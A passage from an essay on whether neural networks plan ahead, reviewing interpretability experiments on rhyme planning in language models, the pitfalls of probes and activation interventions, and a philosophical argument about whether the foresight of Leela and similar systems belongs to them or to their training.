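Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Maar and colleagues count this as evidence of forward planning, but an improvising model that attended to the first line would respond the same way.

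Their other main test concerns the words before the rhyme. They removed the last word from each second line a model had written and asked the same model to complete the line without seeing the first one. For example, a model might be given "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If it had written the line to lead up to an "-ick" rhyme, it should supply one more often than chance. All 23 models passed this test. For lines written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

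In an example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models, starting from 1 billion parameters.

That conclusion may be too strong, because rhyme sounds are correlated with topics. Many common "-ight" words concern light and darkness, so the steering vector may carry some of that subject matter as well as the sound. The model could then write about something golden because of the topic and end on "light" without having planned to. Unsteered lines have a similar problem, since a first line about the night makes a second line on the same subject more likely. Researchers could test this by using first lines whose last words share a sound but whose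 topics vary widely, or by steering between two sounds within the same topic.

### Whether the line prepares for its ending

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on the Qwen-3 family and got a more negative result. They gave the models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

In attribution graphs, the larger models showed little sign of planning a rhyme when they began the second line. Near its end, features that respond to the approaching end of a line seemed to make the model attend back to the first line, which brought in features for the rhyme sound. When the researchers amplified these line-end features, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These results are mostly what one would expect if the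 models were improvising.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters they changed more than random sampling would explain.

Those changes could have prepared for the new rhyme or merely made the line different. To find out, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each second line, then had the model complete both with the steering on. If the steered version had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after that version. It did so about equally often after both. The two larger models produced the new rhyme slightly more often after the steered version, but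 Hanna and Ameisen see no strong backward planning.

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the difference in results may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, so the rhyme sound was available whether or not the line led up to it. This could hide slight preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could guide the model to the rhyme. That makes their test more sensitive to slight preparation, but it also makes a shared topic more likely to look like a plan. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

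Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They inserted such features into the openings of children's stories, where no rhyme was needed. A sentence about a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it became one about a cat "in the night". Steering towards "dream" sometimes produced "recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

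### Which position carries the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering had an effect only at the line break. Among the open models they tested, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui found a similar pattern using activation patching in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from one line to the other and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the source line's last word. In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear" although the prompt ended in "fright".

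In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at the same point, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of lines. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, the rate rose to 67%. The same replacement produced the other rhyme 0% to 7% of the time in the other 13 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at Llama's line break.

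Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads that move information from the last word to the line break. Replacing these heads' output produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing that of randomly chosen heads never did.

This is good evidence that the model uses what is stored at the line break, but the stored information may be only a rhyme sound. If the heads copied the sound of "fear" from one token to the next, patching would have the same effect, and the model could still select "appear" only when it reached the end of the line. Ma and Rui also did not measure whether the words before the rhyme led up to it.

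An experiment by Maar and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model plans a particular word. They compared first lines that strongly suggested "night" as the ending of the second line with others that suggested "light". Steering at the line break changed how often the second line ended on the target word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and up to 50 in Gemma 3 27B. "Night" and "light" rhyme, so the rhyme sound alone cannot explain the change. But the first lines may also have differed in topic, and the researchers report results for only one test prompt.

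A model may also get its rhyme from tokens other than the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to only one of the last word and the line break, it still rhymed well and prepared for the rhyme. It failed when they blocked both. They point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations at the last word in Haiku. A model that ignores the line break could in principle select its rhyming word one token earlier, so a negative result at the line break does not prove that it improvises.

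In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads that read the rhyme information while the model writes the second line. In four couplets, patching those heads alone recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second. So even in a model that prepares for its rhyme, much of the preparation may start late.

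### A stress test on four small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two versions of Qwen3. Jacopin used transcoders published by other groups and tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and inserted one for a different word, at every position in turn and at eight strengths.

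As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position, but this time that position was next to the rhyming word, and intervening at the line breaks had no effect. The effective position was the last token of the prompt in six of the seven combinations and the token before it in the seventh. The inserted word reached a probability of 85% in Llama and 48% in Gemma, but less than 1% in every combination with Qwen3.

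An effect next to the output may be weak evidence of where a model makes its decision, since anything inserted there has a direct path to the next word. Jacopin checked this with random features and random directions in three of the combinations. The random features also had most of their influence at the last token, where they promoted their associated words, but their effects were far smaller. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of its word above 0.0004%, compared with 48% for the real feature. In the best Qwen3 combination, however, the real feature did only four times better than the best random one. Jacopin concludes that the location of the effect is partly a general property of these models, whereas its size in Gemma and Llama is specific to the rhyme features.

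In these first tests the model had only one word left to write, so it had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break before the fourth line and intervened there while the model wrote the whole line. This was closer to the original experiment and produced 8,640 lines. The inserted word now tended to appear immediately. In Gemma with its smaller transcoder, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme did not change to match. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

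Jacopin's final test used activation patching, which, unlike the earlier tests, does not depend on having found the right features. Two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. In one poem, Jacopin replaced the activations in every layer at the line break after that word with those from the other poem. Gemma 2 2B then wrote a fourth line with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. If patching had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

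The model kept to its own poem's rhyme in only about 30% of lines, so even a complete transfer could not have changed every line. But 11 lines are less than 1%, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The patch did affect the text, since 33 lines opened with the last word of the other poem's third line, compared with 4 normally. So the line break held information about that word, but the model did not detectably use it for the rhyme.

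In an earlier version of the paper, Jacopin concluded that these models improvise, but after criticism from reviewers, he or she now claims only that the tests did not recover a plan at the line break. The patching test covers only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on the prompts the test required. The features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so suppressing them did not remove an existing plan, whereas the Haiku experiment did. None of the results applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin estimates is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the study.

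### Why the results differ

Four of the studies intervened at the line break, but they changed different things there and counted different outcomes as success.

| Study | Models | Change at the line break | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Insert a feature for a word | The line ends on that word | 70% of cases in 25 poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Add the average difference between two rhyme sounds | The line ends in the new sound | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
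| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Replace the activations in every layer | The line ends in the new sound | 67% in Gemma 3 27B, 0% to 7% in the others |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Replace the activations in every layer | The line ends in the new sound | 0.9%, against 0.3% without patching |

Model size probably explains part of the difference, since the smallest models rhyme poorly and show the least sign of planning. It cannot explain all of it, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost eight times larger, does not. Google's design or training of the Gemma models may also matter. The way the models tokenize commas seems unlikely to be the reason. Gemma 3 treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them, but Maar and colleagues found the same contrast and their example lines have no comma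 at the end. Anthropic could test whether Haiku resembles Gemma by running Ma and Rui's patching experiment on it, which would not require a transcoder.

Transcoder width affects which features researchers can find. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, while two of the transcoders Jacopin used for the main tests on Gemma and Llama have about half a million each. A narrow transcoder might combine many rhyming words into one feature or miss a planned word. Width cannot explain the negative patching result in Gemma 2 2B, because that test used no transcoder. Researchers could measure how much width matters elsewhere by training transcoders of several widths on Gemma 3 27B, where the line break is known to matter, and checking at which widths features for planned words appear.

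The effective position may have moved because the researchers chose features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" backwards to features at the line break that had contributed to it. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and instead searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features are likely to make a model produce a word at once, as happened with "around". In Haiku, by contrast, the inserted "green" usually appeared at the end of the line. Researchers could separate the effect of the features from that of the model by finding both kinds of feature in one model and inserting each at the same line break. Even Jacopin's choice between two plausible features for one Qwen3 model changed the size of the effect by a factor of almost 10,000.

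A model has nothing to plan when the prompt stops just before a poem's last word. But Jacopin found no change of rhyme at the line break even when the model had a whole line to write, so the prompt's layout explains less than it might seem to.

How a study measures success can change its conclusion. In one of Jacopin's tests on Gemma, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but many of those lines had opened with the inserted word and then repeated it or rhymed with it. When Jacopin counted only lines without the inserted word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Ending on a particular word, ending in a particular sound and preparing for either are different things, so a study that measures one may find no evidence of another.

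A single experiment could address several of these differences. Researchers could write pairs of first lines that share a rhyme sound and general topic but lead a model to different last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". They could then copy the model's activations at the line break from one poem into the other, and check the last word and whether the words before it fit. This should make little difference if the model had stored only a sound, but should change both the last word and the words before it if the model had stored a word and was writing towards it.

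### A newer Claude model

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet, and the sentences describe it as planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit" before it writes the word.

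This result suggests that Haiku is not the only model that selects a rhyme early. The method also avoids one weakness of probes, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which word to look for. But a translation of activations is still an interpretation, and a fluent sentence about a plan can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. A system that writes explanations might describe a plan even if the activations only contained information about rabbits and rhymes. A more direct test would be to replace those activations with ones that the method translates as a plan for "habit". If Opus 4.6 then wrote a different line leading up to "habit", the description would have identified something the model uses.

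## The charge that planning is read into correlations

A critic can doubt every method researchers have used to find plans, not only the one that translates activations into sentences. A probe may find information that the network never uses, and an intervention may create the effect it seems to reveal. An explanation may fit a network that has learned nothing, and researchers may label an ordinary feature for a word a "planned word". If these doubts were always justified, no evidence would support premise 3.

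### Probes that solve the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing that the network has done it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had never learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

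$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on random labels. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed the accuracy on parts of speech.

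*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but a control has to match the shortcut a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in activations from a model's written reasoning will work. Patches from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where the activations came from. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels. A probe for an upcoming rhyme needs a similar control for the topic of the first line.

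Even a selective probe may read information that the network does not use. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this one of the method's main limitations. Researchers train the probe after the network, so the probe's score does not show what the network does with the information. In one experiment the review covers, researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

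The best planning studies answer both parts of this objection. The probe for Leela's third move did far better than the same kind of probe on a copy with random weights, and the Sokoban probes easily beat probes that saw only the nearby squares. The trained networks had therefore computed something that the probes could not easily have computed on their own. Both groups of researchers then changed the activations to test whether the network used them. The objection still applies where probes are the only evidence, as in Dong and colleagues' work on predicting whole responses. This matters because in Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there hardly ever changed the rhyme.

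### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead researchers, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$

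Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also carries $x$, but it is disconnected from the output. The second unit could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

Suppose a researcher patches only the direction that combines the first two units equally, copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the normal output for input 5, but only because the patch used a difference in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the network passes its input through the first two units.

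Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary. They searched automatically for the direction that most changes the model's answer when patched. In one MLP layer, patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while replacing all the layer's activations instead strengthened the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, so they accept that one as genuine.

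Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, Makelov and colleagues' example of a genuine direction. Removing its disconnected part reduced its effect by 80%, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one unit that produces the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues see such results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also note that patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components may share one signal.

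Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that does not depend on settling this dispute. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. If researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}$

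Part of a layer can have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the rest of the layer pushes the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP layer, the rest would have to push back by about 55 percentage points. A large effect from one part does not show that the network normally relies on that part.

In one experiment, a search that rewarded larger effects found a direction that moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing its entire input did. Across the experiments, most of the excess disappeared when the search aimed instead to match the effect the network itself produces, so the search's original goal had created most of it.

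The main planning results are less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers did not choose what to change by searching for the largest effect. Jenner and colleagues replaced all of Leela's activations on a square, and Ma and Rui replaced all of Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break. In the Sokoban experiments, the steering directions came from probes trained to detect the plan, not to alter the agent's behaviour.

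Another problem with steering is that researchers choose its strength, and results from the same multiplier are hard to compare across models. When Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiment on three models, the steering vectors ranged in length from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by the same factor makes very different changes. Steering cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, but slightly weaker steering raised Gemma 2 2B's rate by 20 percentage points.

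Suppressing a feature that is already active is usually better evidence than inserting one, because the model produced the suppressed feature by itself. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" is therefore better evidence of planning than inserting "green".

### Dead salmon and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes each have a 5% chance of seeming active by accident, about 500 of them will.

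Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply the name to a similar failure in AI research, in which a method finds a plausible explanation in a network that contains no relevant mechanism. They list such reports for probes, features, circuits and causal methods, mostly from networks with random weights. They also probed BERT, an early language model, for whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Random layers still pass on much of the information in the words, so a probe can find it without any learned computation.

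They propose running the same method on $B$ random networks and calculating

$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$

where $k$ is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is $1/101$, or about 0.01.

Researchers have already repeated some planning experiments, including the chess probe, on random networks. Jacopin ran another such comparison on Gemma 2 2B. Inserting a rhyme feature just before the last word had multiplied that word's probability by almost ten million, but in versions of the model with random or shuffled weights, the same procedure multiplied it by 99 at most. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues consider such comparisons a low bar, because a network that passes has learned something, but not necessarily how to plan.

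A second problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part. They found 85 sub-networks that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical operations to its units, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

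The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, but they are also far larger, and nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model.

More varied interventions can rule out some rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system in which units $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only $A$ fits the system's normal behaviour, as does one that mentions only $B$. But if researchers set $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the $B$-only explanation fails to predict. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the $A$-only explanation in the same way, so a correct explanation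 must include both units.

Gemma 3 27B seems to have this kind of redundancy, since it failed to rhyme only when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to both the line break and the word before it. Someone who blocked attention to only the line break might have concluded that the line break played no part in the rhyming.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues consider the view that explanations need not be unique if they help people predict and control a system. This may satisfy an engineer, but two equally useful explanations could differ on whether anything in the system represents the future. Other differences need not affect premise 3. If one explanation locates a planned rhyme at the line break and another locates it at the word before, both support the premise as long as, in each, the model uses the rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. The premise would be in doubt if an explanation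 with no representation of the future fitted the results of all the same interventions equally well.

### Ordinary features with a special label

Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features appear simply to represent the planned word and do not respond specifically to planning. A critic can therefore object that researchers find an ordinary word feature active before the word appears and merely label it a plan.

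Jacopin measured the share of active features that pointed to the coming rhyme, both at line breaks and in the middle of lines. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share was 1.02% at line breaks and 2.06% in the middle of lines. Someone who looked only at the line breaks would have found features for the rhyme and might have called them a plan, even though such features were about twice as common in the middle of lines. In Gemma 2 2B, the shares were 0% and 0.28%. These figures come from one poem per model, so the exact rates matter less than the need to compare line breaks with other positions.

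Whether a feature is part of a plan depends on what it does, not on which word it represents. The word "milk" means the same on a shopping list as on a carton, but the list is a plan because the shopper uses it to decide what to buy. To count as planning, a feature that represents a word must be active before that word is due, cause the model to write it, and change the words leading up to it.

A feature for a coming word can also be present without helping to choose the word before it. When the Qwen-3 models had to choose between "el" and "la", their features for the coming Spanish noun responded to the English word. An English noun such as "octopus" has no grammatical gender, so a feature for it does not by itself indicate which article to use.

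Hanna and Ameisen found that the middle-sized models had far fewer "accountant" features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". In the correct cases, a larger share of the prompt's influence on the output also passed through these features. Steering the models with the features often produced the planned noun but seldom produced "a" or "an". The features therefore seem to affect the article only where the sentence needs one, so they are not just another instruction to write "an".

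The word "planning" can also suggest that the model has intentions. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human terms can be useful, but they recommend that researchers not attribute intentions to a model just because its outputs look human. Describing what a feature does, and when, avoids assuming intent and, unlike the label alone, gives critics something to test.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares planning with three rival explanations. Breadcrumbs are information about the text or position so far that helps now and also happens to help later. Association is a learned link between the present input and a later output, such as the link between carrots and rabbits. An artefact is a result produced by the researchers' method. "Planning" includes look-ahead and backward planning, and only the last row tests for planning in the strict sense. A "no" means that the explanation gives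 no reason to expect the result, though it may not rule the result out.

| Observation | Planning | Breadcrumbs | Association | Artefact | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a later output from earlier activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chess, Sokoban and many language models |
| The probe does much better than on a random network or the raw input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Chess, Sokoban |
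| Replacing all the activations at one place changes the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Chess, Gemma 3 27B |
| Random features or directions work about as well as the chosen ones | No | No | No | Yes | Nearly so in one Qwen3 test, but not in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B |
| Suppressing an active feature changes the later word and the words leading up to it | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
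| The earlier words change even when only the planned word differs and the topic stays the same | Yes | No | No | No | A proposed test |
| Changing the predicted result of one option changes the choice | Yes | No | No | No | Sokoban, for routes that run into walls |

The results in the second and third rows are evidence against an artefact, but none of the results in the first three rows distinguishes planning from breadcrumbs or association. Replacing activations shows that the network uses what they contain, but not that they contain something about the future, because a network can also use information about the present to produce a later output. For example, Gemma 3 27B may store only the sound of the line it has just read.

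To exclude that possibility, researchers have to change what the system represents about the future while keeping the present the same. Bush and colleagues came closest to doing this when they left the Sokoban board as it was and changed only the arrows representing the agent's later moves. The agent usually took the new route, so the arrows cannot be just a record of the board.

The evidence from Leela is less direct because the replacement activations came from a slightly different position. They may have partly encoded the pieces on that board rather than a later move. The attention heads that matched the piece due to arrive are better evidence of look-ahead.

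The first line stayed the same when researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, so association is a poor explanation for the model's switch to "habit". But "habit" rhymes with "rabbit", and the example is a single couplet. Language models have yet to be tested with pairs like "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper" on many prompts that allow two endings on the same topic.

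## Whether the foresight belongs to the system or to its training

A critic could accept every experiment on Leela and still deny that the network has foresight of its own. Training repeatedly adjusted Leela's weights to bring its outputs closer to the target. If computing the rook's later move helped, training would have kept that computation, much as natural selection keeps a useful instinct. Leela need not understand why the computation is useful. On this view, premise 4 can be false even if premise 3 is true.

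### Reasons that nobody has

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs out, which leaves more food for itself. An observer can see the reason for this, but the chick benefits without understanding it and has "no Need to Know" it, as Dennett writes in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009).

Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why a trait exists, even if nothing has ever represented it. He compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to collect food from water. Both have features that exist for strikingly similar reasons. People who make lobster traps have understood most of those reasons and explained them to one another, and one inventor set them out in a patent application. But nothing in the larva's brain represents the reasons for its sieve, which evolved blindly through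 natural selection.

Dennett introduced the term in his 1983 paper *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*. His example is a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches. To do this deliberately, the bird would have to work out that the predator will soon find the chicks, that the predator would rather chase an adult it could catch, and that a dragging wing would make the bird look catchable. Dennett considers this extremely unlikely and thinks the bird probably just feels a sudden urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance". But the display evolved because it deceives predators, so he attributes the reason for it to the evolving genotype rather than the individual bird. He treats the eye spots on a moth's wings the same way. The reason for them still helps us predict where they occur, since we would not expect them where the moths' only predators are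 bats, which see poorly.

The neat stone circles on Spitsbergen look designed, but they result from repeated freezing and thawing and serve no purpose. Living things are different. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett holds that "there were reasons long before there were reason-representers", a line quoted in *Dennett's Project*, a review of the book. He also gives a rule, similar to Morgan's canon, that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if we can explain its competence without it.

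*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) objects that the term "free-floating rationale" treats an idea as a thing. Benzon thinks the reason for the broken-wing display is a concept in the minds of observers that corresponds to a pattern in how the bird, its chicks and the predator interact. Dennett had compared free-floating rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist thought of the concept. Premise 4 does not depend on which of them is right, because neither places the reason in the bird.

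### Reasons for a mechanism and reasons within it

The critic argues that Leela's look-ahead is like a cuckoo chick pushing eggs out of the nest. The reason for each behavior is free-floating, meaning that the chick or the system does not itself represent it, so the critic concludes that the foresight is not Leela's own.

The last step does not follow, because why a mechanism exists does not settle what it responds to while it operates. In the "an accountant" experiment, training favoured the computation behind "an" because it lowered prediction error, and nothing in the results suggests that the model represents that aim. But the model wrote "an" because of its features for the coming noun, and this reason operated inside the network. If those features represent only the topic of the sentence, there is no such reason, but then the example already fails premise 3.

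A hypothetical second cuckoo chick can predict which objects in the nest will hatch and compete with it for food, so it pushes out the eggs but leaves a pebble alone. Evolution would have favoured this ability for the same reason it favoured the ordinary chick's routine, and the second chick would know just as little about evolution. But it would push out an egg because it predicted that the egg would hatch into a competitor, and in that sense the foresight would belong to the chick.

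| Case | Why selection or training kept the mechanism | What the system represents when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| A cuckoo chick pushes out eggs | The chick gets more food | Possibly nothing about the future |
| A small transformer stores sines it may need later | Its later predictions improve | The sine, but as far as anyone has shown, not its later use |
| A language model writes "an" before "accountant" | Its predictions improve | The coming noun, unless the features represent only the topic |
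| Leela sacrifices a knight | Its output matches the search more closely | The rook's later move |
| The Sokoban agent keeps a corridor clear | It earns more reward | A route for the box at the far end |

The critic is right about the cuckoo and probably about the stored sines. In the other cases, the argument ignores the last column.

Someone who assigns goals by how well they predict behaviour would also separate a model's aims from its training objective. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but Frankish thinks that saying it wants to do this is much less useful than saying it wants to play the "chat game". To predict its answers about Balzac's wedding from a desire to predict the next word, we would have to credit it with very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and we would gain almost nothing over knowing how its developers designed and trained it.

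### Leela and the search that trained it

Natural selection never looked ahead, so there is no one else to credit with the cuckoo's foresight. Leela's training did include looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues explain that its training games came from self-play, in which a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaGo's, guided by a Leela network, chose every move. The program counted how many times the search visited each available move, written $N(s,a)$ for move $a$ in position $s$, and turned the counts into a target for the policy network:

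$\pi(s,a) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$

If 750 out of 1,000 visits went to a knight sacrifice, the target for that move was 75%. Training then adjusted the network's own probabilities $p(s,a)$ to reduce

$-\sum_a \pi(s,a) \ln p(s,a)$

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

This gives the critic a better argument than the cuckoo example does. When the search favoured a sacrifice, it had usually examined the later moves that justified it. Perhaps the search had the foresight, and Leela only stores the results.

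However, the policy target covers only the moves available in the current position. The search may have examined a rook move two turns later, but the target for the knight sacrifice doesn't include it. Leela could learn from other positions that the rook move wins once the file is open, but it would still have to connect that move with the sacrifice. Leela therefore developed its representation of the later rook move to match the target, rather than copying it from the target. The search also relied on a Leela network for its suggestions and estimates, so the target depended partly on Leela's own output.

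Leela also looks ahead in positions for which it probably has no stored answer. Sandmann and colleagues think that the "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer favours the right move but the final output does not, most likely never occurred in training. They tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the single link from the third move's target square, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. An answer recalled from memory should not depend on a link that carries information about a later move. In the rest, the right move stayed first, so other links or learned habits were enough to keep it there.

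When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search visited the right move more often than any other in 99.4% of them. Leela got all of these puzzles wrong, so it does not faithfully reproduce what the search would do. That alone does not show that the look-ahead belongs to Leela rather than to its training, since a network that had memorized the search's choices imperfectly would also differ from it. But Leela's mistakes tend towards safe moves, which looks more like a general rule applied in the wrong positions than like imperfect memorization.

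Suppose two students study the same teacher's chess analyses. One memorises the best move in each position, and the other learns to work out why it wins. If the teacher adds a piece that blocks the final check after a winning sacrifice, the first student may still recommend the sacrifice, while the second can see that it no longer works. The teacher deserves credit for training the second student, but the student did the calculation. When Jenner and colleagues made changes of this kind, Leela lowered its probability for the move that had been winning. However, they had selected changes with that effect, so the result does not show how reliably Leela responds to such changes. Its look-ahead also works best in certain types of combination, so it falls somewhere between the two students.

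Language models learn from poems, and many poets planned their rhymes. If a model recites a famous sonnet, the lines lead up to their rhymes because the poet planned them. But a printed poem leaves out the rhymes the poet rejected, whereas Leela's targets at least recorded how the search divided its visits. A model therefore can't copy a poet's planning directly from the finished lines. It may learn to imitate the result without planning, or it may learn to plan. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which is hard to explain as repeating a poet's plan.

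### Tests of ownership

The comparison with the students suggests testing whether a system can work out answers it has not stored. Researchers can also test whether it revises its plan when circumstances change and whether it represents the plan's goal.

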